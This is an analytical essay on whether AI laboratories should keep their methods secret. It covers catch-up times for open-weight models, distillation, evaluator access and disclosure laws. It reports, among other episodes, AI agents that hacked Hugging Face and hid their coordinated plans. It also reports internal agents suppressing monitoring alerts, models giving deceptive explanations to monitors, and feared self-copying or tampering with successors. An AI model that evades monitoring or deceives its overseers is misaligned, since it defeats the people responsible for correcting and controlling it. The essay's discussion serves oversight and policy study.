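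OpenAI was more secretive about o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It published no training recipe and hid the model's full reasoning from users. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) dates the release of o1's preview version to 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, 130 days later, on 20 January 2025.

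DeepSeek also published a paper explaining how it had trained R1. It gave a model problems whose answers a program could check, such as those in mathematics and programming, and rewarded it for correct answers. An experimental version learned to reason this way without first studying human-written examples, and its score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%. The paper also described the algorithm, later stages of training and approaches that had failed, though DeepSeek didn't release its training data. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether o1 was trained the same way, but other developers now had a published method for training a reasoning model and didn't need OpenAI's.

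R1 was 12.1 points behind o1 on a combined score that Cloutier and colleagues calculated from several tests. An updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview came out. They also found that open-weight models took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to pass GPT-5.2, the first strong models built to work as agents. They conclude that the time to catch up has halved with each generation of models. The trend rests on three generations and on tests that the analysts chose themselves, so it would be rash to extend it far.

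A product can help rivals simply by existing, because other laboratories put more effort into a breakthrough once they know it can be done. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares this to the four-minute mile in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Its example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, using limited public information.

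### How far behind the followers are

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. It compared the models on an index that combines many tests. For each day, it found the most recent leading closed model that was not significantly better than the best open-weight model, and counted the time since that closed model's release. The estimate rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score strictly higher. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

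The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It found that two Chinese models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Open-weight models from most of 2025 had lagged by 6 to 10 months. GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two, was 4 months behind on short tasks and almost 7 behind on long simulated attacks, though AISI considers the second figure weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag of the newer GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months.

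These lags in performance may understate how long ideas stay secret, because they start when a company releases a model, and the company may have had the important ideas much earlier. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. If a developer had a method 7 months before releasing a model, and rivals match the model 4 months after its release, the method may have stayed secret for 11 months.

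A withheld method may have stayed secret for only a few weeks, even if rivals took months to match its performance. Suppose a lab releases a model seven months after discovering the method behind it. A rival hires someone who explains the method a month after its discovery, but then needs ten months to buy chips and train a model. The rival catches up four months after the release, although the secret lasted only a month. Rivals took over a year to match GPT-3, even though hardly any of its method was secret.

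A follower can raise its scores by training specifically for well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models* suggests that such tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Closed laboratories also keep some of their strongest models unreleased, so their lead is larger than it appears.

### What four months is worth

If the length of the tasks AI can do doubles about every four months, a four-month lead is one doubling. When the leader's model can do a task that takes an expert 16 hours, the follower's can do one that takes 8. Four months later, the figures are 32 and 16. The follower has reached the leader's old position, but the gap has grown from 8 hours of work to 16.

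Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports an AISI estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a lag of 4 to 7 months is 0.85 to 1.5 doublings, so the leader can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. A lag can shrink in months without shrinking in capability. If the lag and the doubling time both fell from 8 months to 4, the leader would still be one doubling ahead.

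Recent progress has also been less even than a steady doubling implies. Some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has seen came in April 2026, from two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged it still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. A few months is enough to patch urgent software flaws, but not to replace a country's old computer systems.

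### Staff, theft and copied outputs

Researchers who change employers can't legally take confidential files, but they take what they know, including which experiments worked. California, where many AI companies are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Epoch AI notes that researchers move in both directions between companies with a lot of computing power and those with less. The richest companies can pay far more, so this movement may help the leaders as much as their followers.

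The line between changing jobs and stealing can be disputed. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken confidential files about its Grok models before leaving to join OpenAI. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for copying files about the company's AI computing systems in 2022 and 2023. The public record is a poor guide to how much people are stealing now, because a verdict can take three years, companies have good reasons not to announce thefts, and they never notice some of them.

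The thief need not be a person. AI agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face could presumably take a competitor's research too.

Copying from outputs is harder to prevent because the company sells those outputs. The follower collects many of a strong model's answers and trains its own model on them, which is usually called distillation. In 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, and in 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Epoch AI says that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens of data from Claude, and that about 4 billion were enough to transfer much of R1's skill to smaller models.

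DeepSeek tried this openly with its own R1, which scored 79.8% on the same kind of competition mathematics. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%, so the method works well when the student model is large enough. Epoch AI doubts that the method can replace large-scale training by trial and error, and warns that copied models may do worse outside the usual tests.

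A model's outputs can reveal a capability even while the training method stays secret. OpenAI could keep o1's training method secret for years and still find rivals selling something similar. A company can avoid this by using its best model only internally, but it then gives up the revenue from selling access.

### Methods without chips

Some people doubt that keeping methods secret matters much, because a method is useless without the computing power to apply it. Epoch AI gives this view considerable support, noting that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A follower that learned every new idea on the day a model was released would still need perhaps three months to train its own version, while the leader kept advancing. Epoch AI thinks that copying ideas and outputs reduces the disadvantage of having a tenth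 of the computing power but probably doesn't eliminate it.

One of the 2010 commenter's examples was the American rule that companies needed permission to export powerful computers and machine tools to the Soviet bloc. This example fits this view better than the commenter may have intended. An export rule for machines can keep working after the corresponding idea has leaked, because a machine tool, unlike an idea, can't be memorised and taken to a new job. The Soviet Union also needed eight years to build a bomb after its first intelligence reports in 1941, partly because knowing what the Americans were doing didn't provide the factories and materials.

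The argument is weakest for the most valuable results. A method that cuts the computing needed by a factor of ten is what a group with a tenth of the chips needs. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the computing that o1 did, although its figure for o1 is speculative. The argument also doesn't apply to a careless company that already has enormous data centres.

Past intervals may be a poor guide to the next one, because AI is starting to change how fast people can rediscover results. Epoch AI expects leading companies to use their best models to speed up their own research, which could widen their lead. Followers will also have better tools. A report from October 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox, which reveal the flaws they repair, into working attacks before users had received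 the update, for roughly $1,000 each. If models become as good at working out a training method from a published result, a laboratory may reveal more than it intends just by announcing what its new system can do.

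## Counting what secrecy costs

A group that keeps its results secret hides them from people who might notice a mistake. In 1940, American secrecy about carbon hurt a dangerous rival by leaving a German mistake uncorrected, but a laboratory that cuts itself off from outside criticism may do the same damage to itself.

### Errors that nobody catches

The commenter who called controlled dissemination "security through obscurity" in 2010 was worried about this kind of error, and thought that discussing AI openly would give LessWrong a chance to keep safety at the centre of the debate.

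The comparison with security overstates the benefit of secrecy in one respect. Hiding a weak lock may help for a while, because a burglar first has to find out that it is weak. But keeping a flawed control method from the public wouldn't hide the flaw from the AGI it was supposed to control. An AGI with goals its makers didn't intend would already be inside their systems, and might be able to read the plans for controlling it.

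Goertzel and Pitt made a more general case for outside criticism in 2012. They cite Linus's law, a saying among open-source programmers that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". They argue that a closed project rarely gets as much criticism as a public one, and that outside theorists can't find specific flaws in a design they haven't seen. They also point out that working out a theory of safe design is much easier than building a system that conforms to it, which suggests that critics need to see the code as well as the theory.

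But Linus's law only holds if people read the code. The Heartbleed bug, which could expose passwords and private keys on a large share of secure websites, sat in public code for about two years before anybody reported it in 2014, because few people had a reason to read the faulty lines. A public AGI project would probably attract more readers, though most of them wouldn't have the computing power to test what they read.

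Goertzel and Pitt also doubt that a closed elite can keep a powerful system out of the wrong hands. Outsiders might subvert its leaders or take the system by force, and a member might defect for money, for power or because of a quarrel. They dismiss any group's confidence that it is immune. Fuchs, after all, passed secrets from one of the most closely guarded projects in history. A leak like that gives a rival the secret without giving the group the criticism that open publication could bring.

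### Showing that there is something to hide

Secrecy also makes it hard for a group to prove that it has done good work. In a LessWrong discussion of the Singularity Institute around 2011, one commenter predicted that even if the institute made real progress, it would consider most of it too dangerous to release. Someone replied that the institute needed to be taken seriously to attract money and researchers, but couldn't release the evidence that might persuade them. Secrecy also made it seem likely to outsiders that the work lacked rigour. The person replying conceded that any group seriously trying to build a safe AI might have to be secretive and accept a bad public image.

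Suppose a donor thinks that one in five groups like this has important results. If every group stays silent, with or without results, she learns nothing from the silence and her estimate stays at 20%. If half of the groups with results would have published something, a group's silence lowers her estimate to about 11%.

A group can get around this by showing its work to a few respected referees who then vouch for it. But the public still has to trust the referees and know whether they saw everything that mattered. AI laboratories ran into this problem in 2026, when they began inviting outside evaluators.

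### Kokotajlo's case against training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads a research nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, thinks that secrecy would be indefensible for AGI itself. In AI Futures' *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in 2025, he gives two arguments. The first is about losing control of the system, and its premises are roughly these:

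1. There is a good chance that somebody will train AGI before the end of the decade.
2. The developer will be able to hide it for some months, and will want to. Kokotajlo guessed that frontier capabilities typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of them. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to stretch this period, because they will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and being shut down.
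3. Only a few dozen people will then be responsible for checking whether the system is trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials will decide which warnings to act on.
4. A hurried and largely automated project will probably produce at least a few failures that the system tries to stop people from noticing and fixing.
5. Once a system is more capable than people and has wide access, one such failure can be enough for a catastrophe.

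He concludes that the likeliest result is a misaligned AGI that the people in charge believe is aligned.

The second argument applies if the system does what its makers intended. The same few people would then have unprecedented power, and could tell the AGI to help them take over the American government. Kokotajlo thinks even decent leaders would still face smaller temptations. For example, they might fear a trial for risks they took earlier and ask the system how to avoid one. He doesn't expect the president to be much of a check on them, because they have a good reason to tell him about the project early. A president who learns about it from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who has already agreed to keep it secret will probably regard the whistleblower as a traitor.

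The second premise has proved only partly true. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced some of what their unreleased models could do, including mathematical proofs, so the public knew that stronger systems existed. But knowing that a model exists doesn't let anyone test it, and the third premise requires only that too few people can. The fourth premise is harder for outsiders to judge, because they are least likely to hear about the failures it describes.

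A reader of the LessWrong version of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* objected to its argument about power. The reader argued that whoever chooses the AGI's goals holds the power, and that publicity only changes who that is. If the developers inform the president, he may take over the project. If they go public and try to organise a democratic decision, the government may subvert it, or the vote may produce a more or less random result because nobody has a reliable way to combine everyone's preferences.

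The reader seems right that publicity can't distribute power by itself, and Kokotajlo accepts that the same small group would still make the decisions. He still expects publicity to bring more people into the argument, and to make a seizure of power less likely because the rest of society would know more about what was happening.

OpenAI's leaders have proposed spreading power more directly. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes a statement by Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed". They compared AI to cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people kept driving. Selling access to a released model distributes some power. But a company that uses a much stronger model internally keeps the most powerful tool for itself, and outsiders can't design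 safeguards for a model they haven't seen.

### Whether openness would arm careless rivals

Kokotajlo used to think openness was bad for humanity because he expected it to cause an intense race, won by somebody who cut corners on safety or used AGI aggressively to seize power. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whether or not the leader announces its milestones, and that the Chinese government will find out about an American project anyway. He notes that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He had also assumed that the best protection against bad people seizing power was for good people to build AGI first, but now thinks good people would be tempted to seize it too.

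Kokotajlo's point about rivals is more convincing for some disclosures than for others. A competitor already working at full speed won't speed up because it hears about a milestone, but it could still use a better training method, which he doesn't propose to publish. His compromise would keep the weights from terrorists while letting the public know what the latest systems can do and criticise the people making the hard decisions. Scientists could study the systems and the developer's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

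The AI Futures post suggests that laboratories promise to publish their best internal scores once they pass an agreed benchmark. They would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model they still use internally, and let their employees criticise the safety case in public without prior approval.

Giving 10,000 researchers access would make copying easier. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of R1's skill. Divided among 10,000 researchers, that is only 400,000 tokens each, which one person could easily use in legitimate work. A rival would have to recruit thousands of these researchers, or a few who asked for far more than their share. A laboratory that monitored access properly would have a fair chance of noticing either.

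The claim that rivals are already going as fast as they can is harder to assess. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they wanted to slow down. If frightening news can make developers consider slowing down, exciting news might make them spend more. But both leaders wanted most of the slowdown to be joint, as one would expect if their companies felt unable to slow down alone.

How much this matters depends on how likely the leading project is to miss something. Kokotajlo expects publicity to bring in 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower. In an invented example, a careful project's system has a dangerous flaw and each reviewer has a 5% chance of finding it. Thirty insiders would all miss it 21% of the time, while 300 reviewers almost never would. These figures are too optimistic because they ignore reviewers' shared blind spots. If there is a 15% chance that nobody could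 find the flaw with the evidence available, the chance of missing it rises to 33% for 30 reviewers and 15% for 300.

To compare this with the danger from rivals, suppose that a missed flaw means disaster, that a careless rival's system has a 60% chance of causing disaster, and that the careful project has an 80% chance of finishing first if it works in secret. The total risk under secrecy is 0.8 × 33% + 0.2 × 60%, or about 38%. If openness brings in the extra reviewers but lowers the careful project's chance of finishing first to 70%, the total risk is 0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 60%, or 28.5%. Openness is safer in this example as long as the careful project keeps more than a 48% chance of finishing first.

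The result is different if the insiders are very good at finding their own mistakes. Suppose the risk from the careful project's own system is 5% in secret and 3% with outside help. The total risk under secrecy is then 16%, and openness is worse if it lowers the project's chance of finishing first by more than about three percentage points, to below 77%. People who trust the leading laboratory to find its own mistakes can therefore reasonably favour secrecy, but their case depends heavily on whether that trust is justified.

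### What happened with unreleased models in 2026

Events in 2026 gave some evidence of how much a laboratory can miss. OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents hacked through several systems over two months without anyone realising what they were doing.

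Outside testers have usually seen a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo also worries that a misaligned model might set up unauthorised copies of itself inside the company developing it, or tamper with its successor, long before anyone outside sees the model.

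Some employees of the laboratories share this worry. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that more than two dozen sources described a rapidly widening gap between AI's power and human control over it. Yeni Safak's *Models seen as too powerful to release*, a summary of that report, adds that insiders were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and that some wanted to stop training them. Sources also claimed that the most advanced internal systems gave deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Outsiders can't check these claims, since the sources are anonymous and the models are private.

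Keeping a model internal stops the public from misusing it, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that this doesn't make the model safe. That seems right, because the July agents did their damage during a test with no customers involved, and a company's own agents may have access to code and computers that it would never give to a customer. Anthropic also said it might slow down or hold back releases even when that was costly, and Business Today reports that it delayed pretraining for a recent model to strengthen security.

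California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November under the state's public-nuisance and unfair-competition laws. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports his allegation that nobody knows the true extent of the risk because OpenAI has not been transparent. He also cited OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That is close to the failure in Kokotajlo's fourth premise, although OpenAI eventually found it. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory had identified the same challenge, and pointed to the technical and independent reports published since July.

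Three researchers at METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety, wrote the main independent report. Its 91 pages give the fullest account of the attack, including how the agents coordinated their plans and tried to hide them. But OpenAI set the terms and limited the investigation to the week of the attack. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight*, the researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

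The investigators also had more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the agents were "very credulous" about the reasoning of the systems they were analysing. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Kokotajlo's thousandfold increase in brainpower would therefore require many people with both permission to look and time to do the work.

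### Who decides what evaluators can publish

OpenAI had no formal right to approve the Hugging Face report, but it could influence it. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information, and METR and Redwood said they also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was lost, but admitted that a fear of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had affected their decisions about the text.

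In September, Amodei said that evaluators working inside laboratories should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence". On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, set out what they thought such independence required in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Reuters later counted more than 200 signatories.

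The signatories wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and to refuse any payment that depended on their findings. They wanted each company to invite several organisations with different expertise, and to let them say where they disagree. In their view, evaluators should be free to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and should be protected from lawsuits and loss of funding if they reach unwelcome conclusions. Evaluators should get the same access as a company's own senior staff doing comparable work. The signatories accepted redactions only through a time-limited process and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

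OpenAI published its own principles four days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they included time to fix problems before findings are published. That seems reasonable when publishing a finding would help attackers, provided the delay has a limit.

The negotiations behind these statements were less friendly. Two people told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take their secrets to rivals. They considered having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

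Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information and was not asking to approve whole reports.

The companies have some reason to worry about leaks. At the earlier example's invented rate of a 1% chance per person per month, six evaluators working for four months have a 21% chance of causing a leak. But a laboratory already trusts many more than six of its own employees with the same information, so the evaluators add little to the total risk. A right of approval is also a crude way to prevent leaks, because a company could use it to suppress a conclusion it disliked even if the report contained no secrets.

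Redaction is much less dangerous but can still do harm. One of Reuters' sources pointed out that what a laboratory considers crucial intellectual property may overlap with what people need to judge a model's risk. An evaluator could then publish a conclusion without the evidence for it, leaving readers in the same position as the Singularity Institute's donors.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce published fairly detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, as did Apollo in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The blogger thezvi quotes more of Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

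| Term | Open letter | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Not specified | Six weeks from early December | Six people for four months |
| Access | Equal to that of highly privileged employees | A handful of models and selected tests, with OpenAI deciding on further requests | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Redactions | Time-limited and for listed reasons only | Intellectual property and other nonpublic information | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
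| What staff tell evaluators | Candid one-to-one conversations | No rule in the published terms | Publishable only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Explaining the limits of the work | Yes | Yes, including requests that OpenAI refused | Yes, including confirmations that OpenAI refused |

Transluce's agreement also prevents it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will study at least one. The public will therefore learn least about the models that no other outsiders can test. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people other than OpenAI's managers will at least read them. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI. Altman had promised "employee-like" access, but Transluce says plainly that it doesn't have this.

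Critics were harsher. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also objected. thezvi was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but noted that none of the four would check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

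### What the law requires

If a laboratory can choose its evaluators and their terms, the public depends on its goodwill unless a law requires some disclosure. After METR's report, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who wants such disclosure to be mandatory, complained that reporting incidents like the Hugging Face attack was still voluntary. That was a fair description of federal law, but California, New York and the EU have passed their own laws.

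| Law | What developers must publish | What they must tell officials | Does it reach internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | A framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a report on each new frontier model at release | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, and regular summaries of risk assessments of internal use | Yes, but the summaries are confidential |
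| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | A framework and reports similar to California's | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Much as in California |
| The EU's AI Act, with duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | A summary of the content used for training | For the most powerful models, notice that they have passed a computing threshold, and serious incidents | Mostly not, if the developer never puts the model on the EU market |

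California's law goes furthest on internal use. Its strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish frameworks that cover the risks of using models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. But the law exempts these summaries from public-records requests. The public report on a model isn't due until the company makes the model available to others, so a model that is only ever used internally might never have one.

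The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack apparently involved neither. It might still count under another clause, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. That clause exempts tests designed to provoke such deception, so lawyers could argue about whether a test of hacking skill is exempt.

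In Europe, a developer that plans to sell a very large model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that it will pass the threshold, which can be well before release. But the preamble to the AI Act indicates that its rules aren't meant for a model used purely for internal processes, as long as no product or service depends on it and it doesn't affect people's rights. A laboratory that used an unreleased model only for its own AI research, the use that worries Kokotajlo most, could probably rely on this and wouldn't have to tell the European public anything about that use.

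### Open about plans, closed about methods

Bostrom's partial openness covers a project's safety work, plans and goals but not its training methods. It is meant to get most of the benefits of scrutiny without helping rivals. Kokotajlo's compromise is similar, but he also wants to publish what the latest systems can do, which Bostrom thought might intensify the race.

Goals and plans are fairly easy to separate from methods. A laboratory can publish the conditions under which it would stop training, and who has the authority to stop it, without helping anyone build a model. It can usually describe an incident too, if it first fixes the weakness involved.

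Safety evidence is much harder to separate from the training method. One of the four claims that Apollo will assess is that OpenAI's training did not give its models an incentive to subvert human control. To check this, Apollo needs to know what data the models trained on and what behaviour the training rewarded, which is a large part of the method. If OpenAI published only the claim, readers could not tell whether it was true. And if a safety technique is also a better way to train models, as learning from human feedback was, publishing it reveals the whole method.

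A laboratory can handle this by showing evaluators its methods and telling the public its conclusions and the limits of the work. Partial openness then depends on sharing selectively with a small group, with the usual risks that someone leaks the material or that the laboratory chooses friendly recipients. It also depends on evaluators being free to tell the public when the evidence was inadequate. Apollo's reports are supposed to list the questions it couldn't assess, so a reader who can't see OpenAI's training data should at least learn which of the four claims no outsider could check.

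## Choosing a form of release and its recipients

A laboratory has many options between publication and silence. It can, for example, show evaluators its methods and tell the public only the evaluators' conclusions. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, universities and campaign groups, describes several other options for researchers who are worried about a result. They can delay it, release it in stages, publish the idea without the trained model, or give it only to people who ask and pass a check. These measures are meant to make misuse harder and gain time to prepare for it, though the Partnership doesn't claim they will prevent it permanently. The value of a restriction therefore depends mostly on how people use that time.

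### Delay

A delay withholds the whole result from everyone, then releases all of it. A researcher can wait until a defence is ready, announce a publication date in advance, or wait until another group is about to publish the same result. Waiting for another group fits the earlier worked example, in which open publication stopped shortening the responsible groups' lead once the careless groups were a month from finding the result themselves. But the researcher has to know how close the other groups are, and in 1939 both Fermi and the French physicists thought they had far more competitors than they did. Outsiders can more easily check a date announced in advance, but that date may come before the defence is ready.

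Other people may also use the time badly. In one of the Partnership's scenarios, an organisation holds back its system while it works on safeguards, and a competitor launches a similar system without any. In another, a researcher who keeps quiet for fear of misuse loses the credit for her discovery. She can partly solve that problem by publishing a cryptographic hash of her paper, a short string of characters that reveals practically nothing about the text. Once she releases the paper, anyone can confirm that it produces the same string, which proves that she had the result first. Until then, the hash won't help her get a job.

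At AI companies, delays have often had more to do with competitors than with safety. According to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, which cites the Washington Post, Google decided in early 2023 to publish AI papers only after it had a chance to use their findings in products. One of its worries was that its published research had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding generative AI papers it considered strategic for six months, and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues before publishing. A former employee said the laboratory had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a rival. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers about security flaws.

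Shipping a product doesn't make its method any safer to publish, so a rule that delays a paper until the product ships isn't a safety rule. It can still improve safety by accident. If careless rivals need about four months to match a leading model, a six-month hold covers most of the period in which the paper would have helped them. But a commercial rule can also let a company withhold embarrassing safety findings from the people who need them.

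OpenAI has had both safety and competitive motives for withholding research. In 2023 its co-founder Ilya Sutskever told The Verge, as quoted by Fox Business, that the company had been "wrong" to share its research so widely, because AGI would be too powerful to give away. He added that competition was, for the time being, a more important reason than safety for revealing so little about GPT-4. A company with both motives can defend almost any secret as a safety measure, which the Partnership lists as a danger. Outsiders can't see a company's motives, but they can ask what would end the restriction and whether the company ever publishes safety results that hurt its own interests.

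### Staged release

In a staged release, everyone gets a weaker version first and stronger versions later if nothing bad happens. OpenAI tried this with GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam.

| Release date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model's size |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
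| August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

The public waited almost nine months for the full model. Four outside research groups studied larger versions earlier under agreed conditions, and OpenAI watched online discussions for signs of misuse. By November it had found no strong evidence of any. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people gave the full model's writing an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the half-size version, so withholding the full model gave people little extra protection. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, and OpenAI's detector missed about 5% of the full model's text.

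Two computer scientists from Brown University had already built their own model of the same size, using about $50,000 worth of computing, and released it in August. So for the last two and a half months, OpenAI was withholding something that people could get elsewhere.

GPT-2 now looks fairly harmless, but OpenAI didn't know that when it withheld the full model in February 2019, and the delay did little harm. A better objection to staged release is that a lack of misuse at one stage is weak evidence about the next. People who run propaganda campaigns don't announce which software they use, and a model may become useful to them only above a certain size. This objection is much more serious for AGI. If a system starts deceiving its overseers only once it is capable enough to get away with it, tests of weaker versions won't reveal the problem.

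### Redaction

A redacted paper gives the conclusion but leaves out details needed to reproduce it. The best-known attempt at redaction concerned H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin each made a version of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general findings without the mutations and methods. Health officials and flu researchers with a good reason to see the details would still receive them.

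The board reversed its advice in March 2012, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The revised manuscripts made the viruses look less dangerous than the first drafts did. For example, Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. The board had also heard evidence that knowing the mutations would help people who monitor bird flu to recognise a dangerous strain. Nobody had found a lawful, practical way to send the details only to those who needed them. The journals published both papers in full that May and June.

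Even if the viruses had been as dangerous as the board first thought, somebody would still have had to decide who could see the unredacted papers. The list would have included laboratories in many countries with different laws on exports and public records. The redaction also came after Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and after colleagues, editors and reviewers had seen the manuscripts. An AI researcher who wants to redact a paper would have to do it before sharing the draft.

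A researcher who withholds details also has to know which ones matter. The Partnership imagines an organisation that misjudges this, and a student reconstructs its system from the published parts and makes it public. Redaction is therefore more useful when the missing part is hard to replace. A capable engineer might find a missing training setting in an afternoon by trying a few values, but couldn't quickly replace a collection of problems that took hundreds of experts a year to write. AI systems that can run experiments will probably shorten the list of details worth removing.

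### Access without possession

In 2022 Toby Shevlane proposed "structured access", in which a developer lets people use a model without giving them a copy, usually by running it on its own computers. The developer can then limit what people do with the model and make it harder for them to copy or modify it. OpenAI had already provided GPT-3 this way. The developer can also withdraw access later by closing an account, whereas it can't recall a published paper or a downloaded model.

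Anthropic used a strict version of this in April 2026. It said it would not offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave access to launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use the model for defensive work on their own products and open-source code, and to share what they learned. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

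Choosing recipients who could fix the flaws was sensible. But organisations outside the programme had to wait for others to repair the software they relied on, and Anthropic, which competes with some of the recipients' rivals, had decided who would be protected first. Its control over access was also imperfect. Bloomberg reported within weeks that a few unauthorised people had been using the model through an outside contractor's systems, and Anthropic said it was investigating. Because it still held the weights, Anthropic could cut those people off, which would have been impossible if it had sent the weights to recipients.

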